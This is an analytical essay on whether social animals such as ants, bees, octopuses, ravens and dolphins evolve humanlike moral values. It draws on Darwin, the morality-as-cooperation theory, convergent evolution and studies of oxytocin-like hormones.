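# Do Social Animals Converge on Humanlike Morality? Evidence from Insects, Cephalopods, Corvids and Cetaceans

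## The claim that social intelligence leads to morality

Charles Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense, or conscience, once its intellect had developed nearly as far as the human one. Many of his contemporaries accepted that the human body descended from animals but denied that conscience did. Darwin wanted to study conscience purely "from the side of natural history", as he might study a physical trait. If he was right, morality is not unique to humans, and a social species with a very different body would also develop a morality if it became intelligent enough.

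Some later thinkers make the stronger claim that such a species would come to share the core of *human* morality. Ants, bees, crows and dolphins all live in societies, and their ancestors split from ours long before anything like a human existed, so their behaviour is some of the best evidence available on this claim.

### Darwin's argument

Darwin starts from the social instincts, which lead animals to take pleasure in each other's company, feel some sympathy for each other and help each other. Some of this help is fixed and instinctive, but the higher social animals often have only a general readiness to help. His evidence was anecdotal and mostly second-hand, such as reports of Indian crows feeding blind companions and of a large male baboon coming back down a hillside to rescue a youngster from a pack of dogs. He thought the social instincts grew out of the affection between parents and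 young, chiefly through natural selection, because communities with the most sympathetic members would rear the most offspring.

The second step in Darwin's argument concerns memory, and the whole theory depends on it. A sufficiently clever animal cannot help remembering its past actions. Hunger and anger are strong but fade, and afterwards the animal can barely recall them, while the social instinct is always present. So an animal that has robbed a companion compares a hunger it barely remembers with an attachment it still feels, and is dissatisfied with what it did. Darwin's example is the swallow. In autumn the urge to migrate can overcome a mother's attachment to her nestlings, and she leaves them to die. If she had enough mental activity, Darwin says, she would reach the south unable to stop picturing her young dying of cold and hunger, and would feel agonizing remorse.

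In the next stage of Darwin's account, the members of a group acquire language and can express their wishes. The common opinion of how each ought to act for the public good then becomes the main guide to conduct. This opinion can only move an animal that cares about praise and blame, and Darwin traces that care back to sympathy. Habit strengthens both the instincts and obedience to the group, until doing the right thing takes no struggle. Darwin remarks that people even say a pointer ought to point, and on his account "ought" expresses little more than the awareness of a rule, wherever the rule came from.

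This explains well why a creature might feel bound, but not what it would feel bound to do, since a lasting instinct can have almost any object. Darwin denied that a clever social animal would acquire "exactly the same moral sense as ours" and gave what he called an extreme case. If people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees kill the drones; mothers would strive to kill their fertile daughters; and nobody would think of interfering. He thought a bee with enough intellect would also gain a conscience, and would feel that it ought to follow its more enduring instincts. Henry Sidgwick answered that a superior bee would want a milder solution, and Frances Power Cobbe objected that the example turned social duty upside down, but Darwin kept it in his second edition.

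Darwin also thought that the social feelings extend only to members of the same association and "by no means" to the whole species. He thought early human morality was limited in the same way. No tribe could hold together if murder and treachery were common within it, yet the same acts against strangers brought no disgrace and often honour. He repeats a magistrate's story from Western Australia about a man whose wife had died of disease, and who believed he owed it to her to spear a woman of a distant tribe. When he was forbidden to do so, he grew thin and could not rest. He later disappeared and returned in good condition, having killed such a woman, according to his other wife. The story is hearsay, and Darwin's pages on "savages" are full of the contempt common in his period. But the story fits his theory, because the man's memory, remorse and strong sense of duty led him to kill a stranger.

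Later in the chapter Darwin is more hopeful. As tribes unite into nations, "the simplest reason" would tell each person to extend sympathy to fellow members he has never met. After that, only an artificial barrier keeps him from extending it to the people of all nations, and sympathy eventually reaches the lower animals as well. By the end of the chapter the social instincts, aided by intellect and habit, "naturally lead to the golden rule". This is hard to reconcile with the hive-bees. Perhaps Darwin was describing the history of one species, in which communities happened to merge and people taught each other by example, since he never says that bees would arrive at the same rule.

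His proposition is also conditional, and he did not believe that any living animal except humans met the condition. He defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions and approve or disapprove of them, and he saw no reason to think the lower animals could do this. Observations of ants or ravens therefore cannot directly refute him, but they can show what a conscience would have to work with: which instincts social life produces, whom those instincts favour, and what conduct groups enforce.

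### The modern claim

The stronger claim, that intelligent social creatures end up with something like human values, rests on three premises:

1. Social life creates problems of cooperation.
2. Intelligent animals solve these problems in similar ways.
3. The solutions amount to humanlike values.

Social life plainly creates problems of cooperation. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2024) describes four equally able foragers, two who share and two who do not. One day luck gives one member of each pair a large haul and the other nothing. The sharer feeds her partner, who survives, while the other unlucky forager dies. When luck turns, the sharer's partner feeds her in return, but the forager who kept everything has nobody to turn to and starves. Sharing is beneficial here because food has diminishing returns. A tenth meal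 is worth little to its owner and a great deal to someone with none. As evidence that the risk is real, the paper cites a finding that large-game hunters among the Hadza, a foraging people of Tanzania, succeeded on average once in 37 hunting days during the wet season. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in The New York Times (2008), generalizes the point, describing much of life as a nonzero-sum game, in which both parties do better if both act unselfishly. This follows from the payoffs, whatever kind of brain the players have.

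Pinker expects similar solutions because reasoning is impartial. If I want you to get off my foot, I can hardly argue that my interests count because they are mine; I have to give a reason that would also bind me. *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion from self-interest. It predicts that agents who have different goals and can negotiate will settle on rules against harm and theft, a commitment to honesty, and punishment for free riders. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026), a philosophical paper about AI, appeals to evolution instead. It argues that any sufficiently intelligent social being is likely to adopt certain norms because they are stable strategies for cooperation and survival.

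However, a problem of cooperation usually has several solutions. A group can limit fights over food by sharing it or punishing thieves, but also by letting one dominant animal eat first, or by consisting of close relatives with little to fight about. Pinker's argument from reasoning also doesn't cover everyone. He qualifies it with the words "Unless I am Galactic Overlord". Someone who does not need your consent does not need to offer you reasons, and an ant colony does not need the consent of most of what it eats.

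The weakest step in the argument is the one from solutions to humanlike values. Sekatskaya's example is a rule against killing members of one's own group, which any social species is likely to adopt because groups without it tend to die out. But honeybees are a social species that has survived for a very long time, even though workers kill drones or drive them out to die, and queens kill rival queens. Darwin thought this killing served the community. In an 1874 letter quoted in the Darwin Correspondence Project's *Moral Nature*, he allowed that lower social animals are under an obligation "not habitually to kill each other", which still leaves room for the killing that honeybees do. Every society needs some restraint on killing to survive. But the human prohibition, at its best, protects people whether or not they are useful to the group, and the group's needs alone are not enough to produce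 that protection.

Agreement among human societies cannot settle whether social intelligence leads to morality. The University of Oxford's *About the Lab*, a page on the work of Oliver Scott Curry's research group, reports that seven types of cooperative morality appear across cultures, and that a follow-up study, which coded the ethnographic records of a further 196 societies by machine, found more support for this. Even if that is right, all of these societies belong to one species, with one kind of brain and one kind of long, helpless childhood. Their agreement might come from the logic of cooperation, but it might equally come from common ancestry. Distinguishing between these explanations requires evidence from animals that evolved social life independently of humans.

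### Sociality and altruism

*Sociality* here means living in lasting groups whose members interact repeatedly. It varies in degree and kind. Female sperm whales are highly social and may spend decades with the same companions. Moths gathered around a lamp are not social in this sense because they don't form a lasting group.

*Eusociality* is group life with shared care of the brood, overlapping generations, and workers that mostly do not breed. In a honeybee colony, one queen lays nearly all the eggs, while thousands of her daughters feed the larvae, build the comb and bring in food. In the University of Edinburgh's *Meeting Aliens* lecture, the palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris points out that eusociality has evolved many times in insects and even in mammals, and predicts that it has almost certainly evolved on other inhabited planets. This is a slight problem for the modern claim, because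 if evolution does repeatedly produce one form of society, it is the form from which Darwin took his example of animals that kill their brothers out of duty.

"Altruism" has two meanings that are easily confused. *Biological altruism* is behaviour that lowers the actor's reproductive success and raises another's, whatever the motive. When a worker honeybee stings a bear, her barbed sting lodges in its skin and tears loose from her body. She dies and loses whatever small chance she had of laying eggs, but the queen and the brood are safer. This is biological altruism whether or not she cared about them. *Psychological altruism* is help that comes from concern for the other, whatever its effect on reproduction. Pinker's example is a mother who stays up all night with a sick child. Her tenderness helps spread her genes, so she may have given up no reproductive success, but it would be absurd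 to call her selfish.

An animal can help another without being concerned for it, so evidence of helping is not evidence of concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) lists ants that rescue trapped relatives alongside dolphins that help groupmates give birth. Both certainly help, but whether either is concerned depends on what goes on inside the helper, which the help alone does not show.

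### Four groups of animals

Ants, bees, wasps and termites have very small nervous systems. A honeybee's brain takes up about a cubic millimetre and holds roughly a million neurons. Termites and almost all ants are eusocial, but most bee and wasp species live alone. Termites are a branch of the cockroaches and evolved colony life separately from the others. In the most integrated colonies, the breeders and the nurses have different bodies. *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return* (Boomsma and Gawne, 2018) describes William Morton Wheeler's proposal, made over a century ago, to regard such a colony as a superorganism, with castes that correspond to an animal's reproductive cells and the rest of its body. These insects test how far cooperation and enforced rules can go without humanlike intellect. The philosopher Rachell Powell thinks they can go very far, and told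 the physicist Sean Carroll in a 2026 interview that these insects are the best case of social norms outside humans, ahead of chimpanzees and dolphins. Powell also said they teach us nothing about how we ought to live.

Researchers can study corvids, the songbird family that includes crows, ravens, rooks and jays, to test whether intelligence and personal relationships produce concern or fairness in a brain that became complex separately from ours. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived about 320 million years ago. A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams but has over a billion neurons in the forebrain, without the layered cortex of mammals. Many corvids keep the same mate for years. Young ravens without a territory roam in flocks whose membership changes, rooks nest in colonies, and grown Florida scrub jay offspring often stay to help raise the next brood.

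Dolphins and whales are mammals that rely heavily on sound and whose ancestors left the land about 50 million years ago. A bottlenose dolphin's brain is somewhat heavier than a human's, and a sperm whale's, at around eight kilograms, is the largest of any animal. Bottlenose dolphins live in communities whose members gather and part from day to day. In some orca populations, sons and daughters stay with their mother for life, while many baleen whales, which filter their food from the water, form looser groups. Of the four groups in this report, cetaceans come closest to Darwin's condition of strong social instincts combined with a powerful intellect, so they are the best place to study how intellect affects those instincts. But they also share with humans the mammalian traits of nursing and attachment between mother and young, from which Darwin derived sympathy. Common descent may therefore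 explain why a dolphin's care resembles a human's where it does.

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are cephalopods, molluscs related to snails and clams. An octopus has about half a billion neurons, more than half in its arms, and Powell notes that cephalopod brains evolved independently. Most species live for only a year or two and never know their parents. Octopuses mostly hunt alone, and though many squid travel in shoals, there is little sign of lasting bonds between them. Because cephalopods are not very social, they cannot disprove a claim about social animals and serve mainly as a comparison. They do bear on a rival idea, that having a vulnerable body makes others matter to an agent. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an embodied agent depends on surroundings it can influence but never fully control, so the welfare of other agents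 becomes relevant to its own survival. An octopus has no shell or bones and has many predators, so if vulnerability and intelligence were enough for care, octopuses should be fairly kind to one another.

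## What counts as humanlike morality and as compatible values

Asking whether ravens or dolphins "have morality" combines three questions. The first, capacity, is whether the species has any moral psychology at all, such as concern for others or a sense that some conduct is out of bounds. The second, content, is whether it values roughly what humans value. The third, compatibility, is whether both parties could act on their own values without either seriously harming what the other cares about. The claim that intelligent social creatures end up like us requires similar content, and anyone who had to live beside such creatures would want compatibility. Evidence that a species has a moral capacity doesn't show that its values are similar to ours or compatible with them.

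The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick points out in *Animal Morality* that a neo-Nazi has a morality in the descriptive sense, because he holds beliefs and attitudes about moral matters, however repulsive. Discussions of animals tend to lose this distinction between having a morality and having a good one. When Binti Jua, a gorilla at Brookfield Zoo in Illinois, cradled an unconscious three-year-old boy who had fallen into her enclosure and kept the other gorillas away, the American Legion gave her a medal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts this and warns that moral creatures need not be nice.

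Whether two parties have similar values is a separate question from whether their values are compatible. Two colonies of the same ant species can have identical dispositions, with each feeding its own brood, foraging as widely as it can and driving foreign ants off its ground. If they occupy the same territory, these shared dispositions will lead them to fight. A bee and a flower share no values, since a flower has none in any ordinary sense, and the bee does not care whether the plant sets seed. Yet the bee gets nectar and carries the plant's pollen. Two parties that do have values can also get along because they want different things, as when two people share a piece of meat and one eats only the fat and the other only the lean.

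The two ant colonies fight because each value is defined relative to whoever holds it. Both colonies hold the value "protect my brood", but it favours different larvae in each. If both instead valued the safety of all larvae, they would have less reason to fight. So it matters which human values another species shares. A species that shared our loyalty to family and country, and regarded other species as we usually regard cattle, would be humanlike in many ways, but we would have reason to fear it.

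### Rival standards for a moral capacity

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, sets the most demanding standard. On her view, morality requires "normative self-government", the ability to do something because you judge it to be your duty. A creature with this ability can ask whether wanting something is a good reason to act. The form of the motive matters as well as its content. A man who keeps a promise grudgingly, because he thinks he should, meets this standard, but a wolf that feeds her pups out of affection does not.

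No known animal meets Korsgaard's standard of asking whether it ought to want what it wants. Monkeys and dolphins seem able to monitor how certain they are, but this falls well short of that. Korsgaard does not accept that apes have even the rudiments of morality, and says that the difference is "not a mere matter of degree". Her critics reply that the standard also excludes young children and some adults, and that people who jump into a river to save a stranger seldom stop to examine their motives. Korsgaard can say that the rescuer is able to reflect even when not doing so, but this does not answer the objection about children.

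The primatologist Frans de Waal looks for what he calls the building blocks of morality: empathy, sympathy, a willingness to help, and a basic sense of fairness. At Arnhem Zoo he watched a chimpanzee called Krom try and fail to get a tyre full of water off a climbing frame. Her nephew Jakie then got it down and set it upright in front of her. De Waal took this to mean that Jakie understood what she wanted and cared whether she got it. He also points to consolation, such as when a bystander hugs the loser of a fight. Observers have reported consolation in rooks, ravens and dolphins too. By this standard, some of the animals in this report may have building blocks of morality.

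But de Waal was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being. He saw little evidence that animals judge actions that do not affect them, whereas humans have explicit rules about what is good for the community. He thought war helped produce these rules, because deadlier conflict between groups made harmony within each group more valuable. So even if other species have the same building blocks, they may not develop humanlike morality, which may itself have arisen partly from hostility towards outsiders.

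Mark Rowlands, another philosopher, sets a much lower bar. He distinguishes moral agents, who are responsible for what they do, from moral subjects, who sometimes act for moral reasons but whom it makes no sense to praise or blame. His example is Myshkin, based on the prince in Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*. Myshkin feels compassion when others suffer and acts to relieve their suffering, but he cannot step back and ask whether compassion is the right thing to feel. Still, it would be odd to deny that his motives are moral. According to Rowlands, they are moral because suffering is bad and reliably causes the compassion that makes him help. Neither Myshkin nor a rat would need to understand this to have moral motives.

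In a 2015 experiment by Sato and colleagues, rats could open a door to let a distressed companion out of a compartment of water. Rats that had been in the water themselves learned to do this faster, and when food was also available, they tended to free the companion first. The rescuer may merely catch the other rat's distress and want the feeling to stop. The philosopher Susana Monsó argues that even this can count as a moral emotion on Rowlands's theory, since the other rat's distress causes it. A sceptic will ask whether running away would have relieved the rescuer's distress just as well.

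Moral subjects can also have bad motives. Duane, a wild chimpanzee and former alpha male, tried repeatedly to lead a female, Lola, away from the group. When she did not follow, he beat her and threw her from a tree, and she died of her injuries. On Rowlands's view, we can call Duane's motives bad without holding him responsible. If Rowlands is right, many mammals and perhaps some birds have a moral capacity. Ants that rescue trapped nestmates would have it only if they feel something that tracks the nestmate's trouble. But a feeling that tracks the suffering of companions may not extend to strangers, so the capacity is weak evidence of how an animal would treat us.

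Fitzpatrick doubts that there is a right answer to what counts as morality. He says Korsgaard and Rowlands are asking what makes moral demands apply to a creature, while the biologists are trying to classify minds. The biologists and their allies mostly agree about what animals can do, for instance that chimpanzees console each other and that only humans put rules into words. They disagree about which set of capacities deserves the name "morality", and no observation could settle that. Similarly, whether a monkey's alarm calls are "really" a language is mostly a question about the word. Fitzpatrick recommends studying the particular capacities instead.

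This seems right about capacity, but the question of content is still a factual one. Whether ravens share food with strangers, for example, does not depend on what we call the behavior.

### From parental care to the group

If moral capacities come in parts, it matters which parts social life produces and whom they benefit. In *Social interdependencies*, van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) start from two deliberately minimal definitions. Minimal morality is a felt obligation to another individual. Minimal normativity is having expectations of how that individual should behave and reacting when it falls short. Both can exist between two animals that each have a stake in the outcome. Most earlier studies looked for something more advanced, such as bystanders who step in to protect the weak.

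They trace both to parental care. A bird foraging away from the nest has to bring back food it could have eaten, so it needs an urge to care that persists when the chick is out of sight. Parents and young also disagree about how much care is due, because the young would benefit from more care than it is in the parent's interest to give. This conflict leads to frantic begging and, at weaning, tantrums, which van Schaik and colleagues interpret as reactions to a disappointed expectation. Parents have expectations too. Common marmosets are small monkeys whose group members help raise the young. In experiments, adults kept sharing food with youngsters who could not get it out of a puzzle themselves, but not when the food was easy to reach. Adults also stop sharing with older youngsters who still beg.

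Touch releases hormones such as oxytocin, which help regulate parental care. Evolution seems to have reused this system for bonds between adults, probably first among relatives, whose interests partly coincide, and later between mates and unrelated friends. In wild chimpanzees, oxytocin rises after grooming with a bonded partner but not after grooming with others. Many primates are also more likely to help an animal that has just groomed them, and van Schaik and colleagues take this to show that the groomed animal feels some obligation to its groomer.

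That inference is the most doubtful part of the proposal. The experiments measure a motivation to return a favour, and an animal might have that motivation without any sense that it ought to return one. Grooming might just put it in a generous mood. The comparison of different kinds of favour is also weak. About 73 per cent of primate studies involving grooming found that animals returned help, compared with 38 per cent of those in which they exchanged tokens, but the difference is not statistically significant. Still, whatever animals feel, the proposal may be right about whom they help and the order in which they came to help a wider range of individuals.

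Each partner in a bond can gain by doing less than its share, so an animal has reason to keep track of what its partner does. Animals usually respond to a shirker by avoiding it and finding another partner. Active punishment is rare, and van Schaik and colleagues expect it mainly where one partner is stronger and both still gain from staying together. Since an animal may need a new partner, it also has reason to notice how other group members treat each other.

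Van Schaik and colleagues think that this evaluation rarely grows into a standard for the whole group. When a male primate tries to kill an infant, most of the group may call out in alarm and protest, but they may be reacting to a threat that could reach them next rather than enforcing a shared rule. They know of no reports of group members reacting when a female abuses another's infant, or when an animal fails to help a friend that has just groomed it. Interfering is risky, especially against a high-ranking animal, and everyone benefits from a more peaceful group whether or not they took the risk. Group-wide standards are more likely where the whole group depends on joint work, as in species that raise their young together, and where interfering carries little risk.

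Van Schaik and colleagues expect animals mostly not to evaluate individuals outside their group, except during dispersal, when an animal leaves its group to join another and strangers become possible partners. An animal can still attack a stranger without evaluating it, and this prediction suggests that the stranger could not get better treatment by behaving well.

Human norms are harder to explain, because some of them cover other tribes and even all of humanity. The proposed explanation is again mutual dependence. Foragers traded valuables such as obsidian knives with other groups and relied on those groups during famines, and language allowed people to negotiate principles across groups. If this is right, people first came to care about outsiders who were useful to them. That explains why people would be honest with trading partners, but it less easily explains why anyone cares about a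 stranger with nothing to trade.

Most of the evidence comes from primates, and the account of bonds applies only to animals that know each other as individuals. Long-paired ravens and dolphins with lasting companions are well suited to testing it, but a colony of many thousands of ants is not. So if ants have anything like obligations or rules, they probably acquired them in another way.

### Morality as cooperation

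The strongest case that other species would share the content of our morality is the theory of morality as cooperation, which lies behind the cross-cultural findings of Curry's group. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, start from game theory. Social life contains several kinds of situation in which everyone can do better by cooperating, each with its own solutions, and on this theory morality is the collection of those solutions. Some are instincts and others are human inventions. The paper covers seven:

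| Problem | Solution | Moral value |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing resources among relatives | Care for offspring, help family | Family values |
| Coordinating for mutual benefit | Join in, follow local conventions, favour the group | Group loyalty |
| Exchanging favours when either side could cheat | Return favours, make amends, take revenge | Reciprocity |
| Settling a conflict without a costly fight | Display strength or courage | Bravery |
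| Settling a conflict with a stronger rival | Defer | Respect |
| Dividing something that both sides want | Compromise, split it | Fairness |
| Deciding who keeps something | Leave it with whoever had it first | Property rights |

None of these problems is unique to humans. Many animals have relatives, rivals and things worth stealing, and contests in which the weaker side gives way are widespread in nature. So the theory provides a definite list of values to look for in other social species when testing the modern claim.

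To test the theory on humans, Curry and colleagues asked whether people everywhere regard the seven kinds of behaviour as good. They searched the ethnographic records of 60 societies around the world and collected 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph for signs of moral approval or disapproval, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis checked the paragraphs they had found relevant. Of the resulting 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where stealing openly could win admiration as a show of dominance, though seven other passages about Chuuk approved of respecting property.

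This is impressive agreement, though the method made it somewhat easier to find, since any mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" counted as approval. The seven values were also not equally common. Respect for property appeared in 54 societies and helping kin in 47, but fairness in only nine. One reason is that the readers counted dividing something as fairness only when it settled or prevented a dispute, and left out the ample praise of sharing in general. Still, fairness has the least support of the seven, and it is one of the values people would most like to find in another intelligent species.

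The theory's idea of fairness is also less generous than the everyday one. One solution to a bargaining problem is to divide the goods according to each side's bargaining power, which gives equal shares only when both sides have equal power. The economist Herbert Gintis, in a comment printed with the study, suggests that weapons helped to make humans more equal, because once any man could kill any other in his sleep, leaders could no longer rule by physical strength alone and had to persuade. Ravens and dolphins have not had such weapons, so they could not have become more equal in this way.

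The main objection is that cooperation can serve bad ends. Bank robbers can be loyal, brave and fair in dividing the money. Curry and colleagues use this example and answer that people condemn cooperation only when it comes at the expense of some larger cooperation, as when the robbers damage the society they live in. This answers the objection when the victims are part of the larger cooperation, but not when nobody is cooperating with them. In their reply to critics, Curry and colleagues predict that people will treat some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. In their instructions for classifying behaviour, they count avenging a relative and going to war to defend the group as cooperative, and describe respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A species could therefore have all seven values and still be as hostile to outsiders as ant colonies often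 are to each other.

A species may also solve a shared problem in a way that humans would find appalling. Burying beetles kill some of their own offspring and feed them to the rest. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, who also comment on the study, note that this is natural selection's solution to the problem of helping kin, whereas people judge it wrong to kill one sibling to save five. Paul Bloom, another commentator, adds that rats and dogs cooperate, and treat cooperators differently from cheats, presumably without any notion of right and wrong. The theory gives good reason to expect that any social species will have some way of dealing with kin, rivals and possessions, but much less reason to expect that we would approve of it.

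### A checklist for the animal evidence

"Morality" covers so much that it is easier to judge animals on five specific points. A species may do well on some and badly on others.

1. Help. Does the animal help others, and does the other's need move it to do so? In a 1964 experiment, rhesus monkeys went hungry rather than take food when taking it gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey, or just found its reaction more unpleasant than hunger. Help is better evidence of concern when it fits the other's particular trouble, or when the helper could easily have walked away.

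2. Fairness. Does the animal object when somebody else gets too little, or only when it does? Experiments on unequal rewards mostly test the latter, and an animal that protests may simply have expected better from the experimenter.

3. Rule enforcement. Do animals that are not themselves the victims stop or punish an offender, and what does the rule protect? Mormon crickets on the march eat swarm-mates that do not march. On a functional account of norms such as Powell's, enforcement can matter whatever the enforcers think, but effective enforcement does not make a rule humane.

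4. Restraint of the strong. What does an animal do when it could take what it wants and nobody could stop it? Large dogs often hold back when they play with smaller ones, and chimpanzees let infants do things that they would not tolerate from adults. Deference by the weak does not count here. Restraint that merely keeps a useful partner from leaving counts for less than restraint that brings no return.

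5. Treatment of outsiders. Do help and restraint extend to individuals beyond the group, including other species? If so, do they continue when the outsider has nothing to offer, or is living on land that the group wants? Attacking outsiders, ignoring them and caring about them are different things, and an animal that ignores its neighbours has not shown that it would spare them if they were in its way.

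## How far convergent evolution can support the claim

If a species does well on all five points, how much this supports the claim that social intelligence leads to morality depends on whether the species evolved the behaviour separately or shares it with others through a common ancestor. All of the more than 6,000 mammal species feed their young on milk, but they are not 6,000 separate pieces of evidence that evolution favours milk. Milk probably evolved once, in an ancestor of all living mammals, and its descendants kept it. Insects, birds and bats, by contrast, evolved flight separately from ancestors that could not fly, so common descent cannot explain why all three have it.

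Convergent evolution is the separate evolution of a similar trait in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. It suggests that the lineages faced the same problem, one with few good solutions. Losos argues in *Convergence, Adaptation and Constraint* that natural selection is often, but not always, the reason species in similar environments converge. For morality, the shared problem would be cooperation, and the solution would be something like concern, fairness or enforced rules.

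The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could replay the "tape of life", small early differences would lead to very different living things, and probably to nothing like the human mind. Nobody can run this experiment, but Powell and Mariscal (2015) argue in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* that lineages can stand in for replays if they really are separate.

Some famous examples fail this condition. *Anolis* lizards on different Caribbean islands evolved the same set of body types, each suited to a particular small habitat. But they may have ended up alike because they all started out as *Anolis* lizards and developed in nearly the same way. Insects and spiders have evolved to mimic ants more than 70 times, but we can infer little from this about what would happen on a planet without ants. A few convergences between very different animals are better evidence than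 dozens between close relatives.

### The camera eye

The camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina, is a much clearer case. Humans, octopuses and some jellyfish all have one. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses could probably detect light but had no complex eye. The laws of optics are the same everywhere and allow only a few ways of forming an image, which is a good explanation of why different lineages arrived at the same design.

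Even so, these lineages inherited some of the same parts. Vertebrates and insects both use the gene *Pax-6* to start building an eye, and two types of light-sensitive cell probably go back to their common ancestor. Gould took shared genes like this as a reason to doubt that the eyes evolved independently. Powell and Mariscal reply that *Pax-6* works more like a switch. Experiments that manipulate the gene indicate that it does not determine how the lens and retina are arranged. On their view, a shared part undermines independence only if it pushed both lineages towards the same result and evolution could easily have produced a different part instead. Kindness raises the same issue, because the animals in question also share some biological parts with us.

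### The last common ancestors

*Independent Evolution of Similar Complex Cognitive Skills* (Osvath, Kabadayi and Jacobs, 2014) averages published estimates to date the last common ancestor of dolphins and apes to about 94 million years ago. That ancestor was probably a small land mammal that already nursed its young and stayed close to them. Dolphins and apes could both have inherited maternal care from it, so a dolphin holding her weak calf up to the surface to breathe is little evidence of convergence.

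A dolphin that helps an unrelated adult is better evidence of convergence, because the common ancestor of dolphins and humans probably didn't do this. But the help may still be an extension of maternal care, which Darwin and van Schaik and colleagues think is how wider bonds began. Kindness in dolphins is therefore weaker evidence than similar kindness in a crow or an ant would be, although it is the easiest for us to recognise.

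Osvath and colleagues give an average date of 296 million years ago for the last common ancestor of birds and mammals, and more recent estimates are closer to 320 million. This ancestor was a four-legged, egg-laying animal that looked something like a lizard. It probably did little for its young after they hatched, in which case birds and mammals evolved their long parental care separately. But they inherited some of the same brain structures. *Social creatures*, a review of the animals that researchers use to study social behaviour, describes a network of linked brain regions that is essential for maternal care, sex, communication and aggression. The core of this network is strikingly similar across the vertebrates. Because of this shared inheritance, a raven's kindness is not completely independent of ours, though it is more independent than a dolphin's.

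The last ancestor we share with insects is also the last one we share with cephalopods, because both belong to a branch of animals that separated from ours before insects and cephalopods diverged. A honeybee is more closely related to an octopus than either is to a human. The date of the split from our branch is uncertain. *Examining the Role of Vasopressin* puts it at about 700 million years ago, whereas *Global map of oxytocin/vasopressin-like neuropeptide signalling in insects* (Liutkeviciute, Koehbach and colleagues, 2016) gives an age of about 600 million years for a hormone system that must be older than the split. These dates cannot both be right, but 600 to 700 million years is a reasonable rough figure.

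That ancestor was probably a small, soft-bodied sea animal with nerve cells but not much of a brain. Barton and Barrett's *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* says that complex centralised brains evolved separately in our own branch, in the arthropods (the group that includes insects) and in the cephalopods. There is no sign that this ancestor lived in lasting groups or looked after its young, so ants' care for their larvae almost certainly evolved independently of ours. It is less independent of the care that bees and wasps give, because all three belong to one order of insects and share many inherited features, rather like the lizards on their islands. Termites are therefore a better second case than bees or wasps.

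### Hormones older than the split

In mammals, the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin act in the brain, where they influence parental care, pair bonds and aggression. If this chemistry inclines animals to kindness, and insects, cephalopods, corvids and cetaceans all inherited it from a common ancestor, then even ants are not a fully independent case of convergence on humanlike morality.

Odekunle and Elphick (2020), in *Comparative and Evolutionary Physiology of Vasopressin/ Oxytocin-Type Neuropeptide Signaling in Invertebrates*, trace the vasopressin/oxytocin family of hormones back to the common ancestor of vertebrates, insects and molluscs. Most invertebrates have one such hormone. Jawed vertebrates usually have two because the gene was duplicated in their ancestor, and cephalopods have two because of a separate duplication. At least 30 families of signalling molecules go back this far,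 according to *Oxytocin Involvement in Body Composition Unveils the True Identity of Oxytocin*. Serotonin, which is important in an experiment that gave octopuses MDMA, is also ancient.

The functions of these hormones vary a great deal between the groups. In dolphin calves, oxytocin in the blood stays elevated for years (*Bottlenose dolphin calves have multi-year elevations of plasma oxytocin*), which fits with a role in keeping mother and calf together. But researchers still disagree about how well oxytocin in the blood reflects oxytocin in the brain. Agustí, Talló-Parra and Tejero-Caballo (2025), in *Tracking epidermal cortisol and oxytocin in managed bottlenose dolphins*, also warn that the cetacean oxytocin system is poorly understood and that the hormone plays a part in negative states as well as positive ones.

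Birds have a close equivalent of oxytocin called mesotocin. Turkeys and hens incubating eggs have more mesotocin-producing cells in parts of the brain than those still laying, though *Neurotranscriptomic changes associated with chick-directed parental care in adult non-reproductive Japanese quail* found no difference in mesotocin in quail that cared for chicks. The most relevant experiment used pinyon jays, a very social corvid. In *Mesotocin influences pinyon jay prosociality*, Duque, Leichner and colleagues (2018) put a jay in the middle of three cages, with another jay on one side and an empty cage on the other. The jay pecked a wire to choose one of two trays. In some trials, both trays gave the chooser a mealworm, but one also sent a worm to the neighboring jay, while the other sent the extra worm to the empty cage.

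Seven jays chose their partner's side about 32 percentage points more often after a high dose of the hormone mesotocin, dripped into their nostrils, than in baseline trials where the choice made no difference to either bird. After salt water the increase was 8 points, too small to show a preference in so few birds. When the chooser got nothing from either tray, there was no evidence that the jays favoured their partners at any dose. The hormone may therefore make jays more generous when they get food whichever tray they choose.

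In ants, the equivalent hormone is inotocin. *An oxytocin/vasopressin-related neuropeptide modulates social foraging behavior in the clonal raider ant* (Fetter-Pruneda, Hart and colleagues, 2021) reports more of it in the brains of foragers than in those of nurses of the same age. Older ants given inotocin travelled further, which was the study's measure of foraging, but only when the colony had larvae to feed. This could mean inotocin makes ants more responsive to the needs of the young. But when other researchers reduced inotocin in a different ant species, the ants moved more and groomed themselves more, while feeding and grooming their nestmates as before. In carpenter ants, inotocin also helps produce the coating that stops foragers from drying out.

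Octopuses and cuttlefish seem to use their versions of the hormone mainly for bodily functions. One of the octopus hormones contracts the muscles of the rectum and oviduct, changes the blood's salt balance and, when given directly to the brain, triggers the jetting that octopuses use to escape. In cuttlefish, the other octopus hormone improved long-term memory. Odekunle and Elphick describe no role in lasting bonds for either. They find that, across invertebrates, hormones of this family are commonly involved in reproduction, feeding and the control of water and salt. The original hormone probably had similar functions, and some lineages later reused it for social life.

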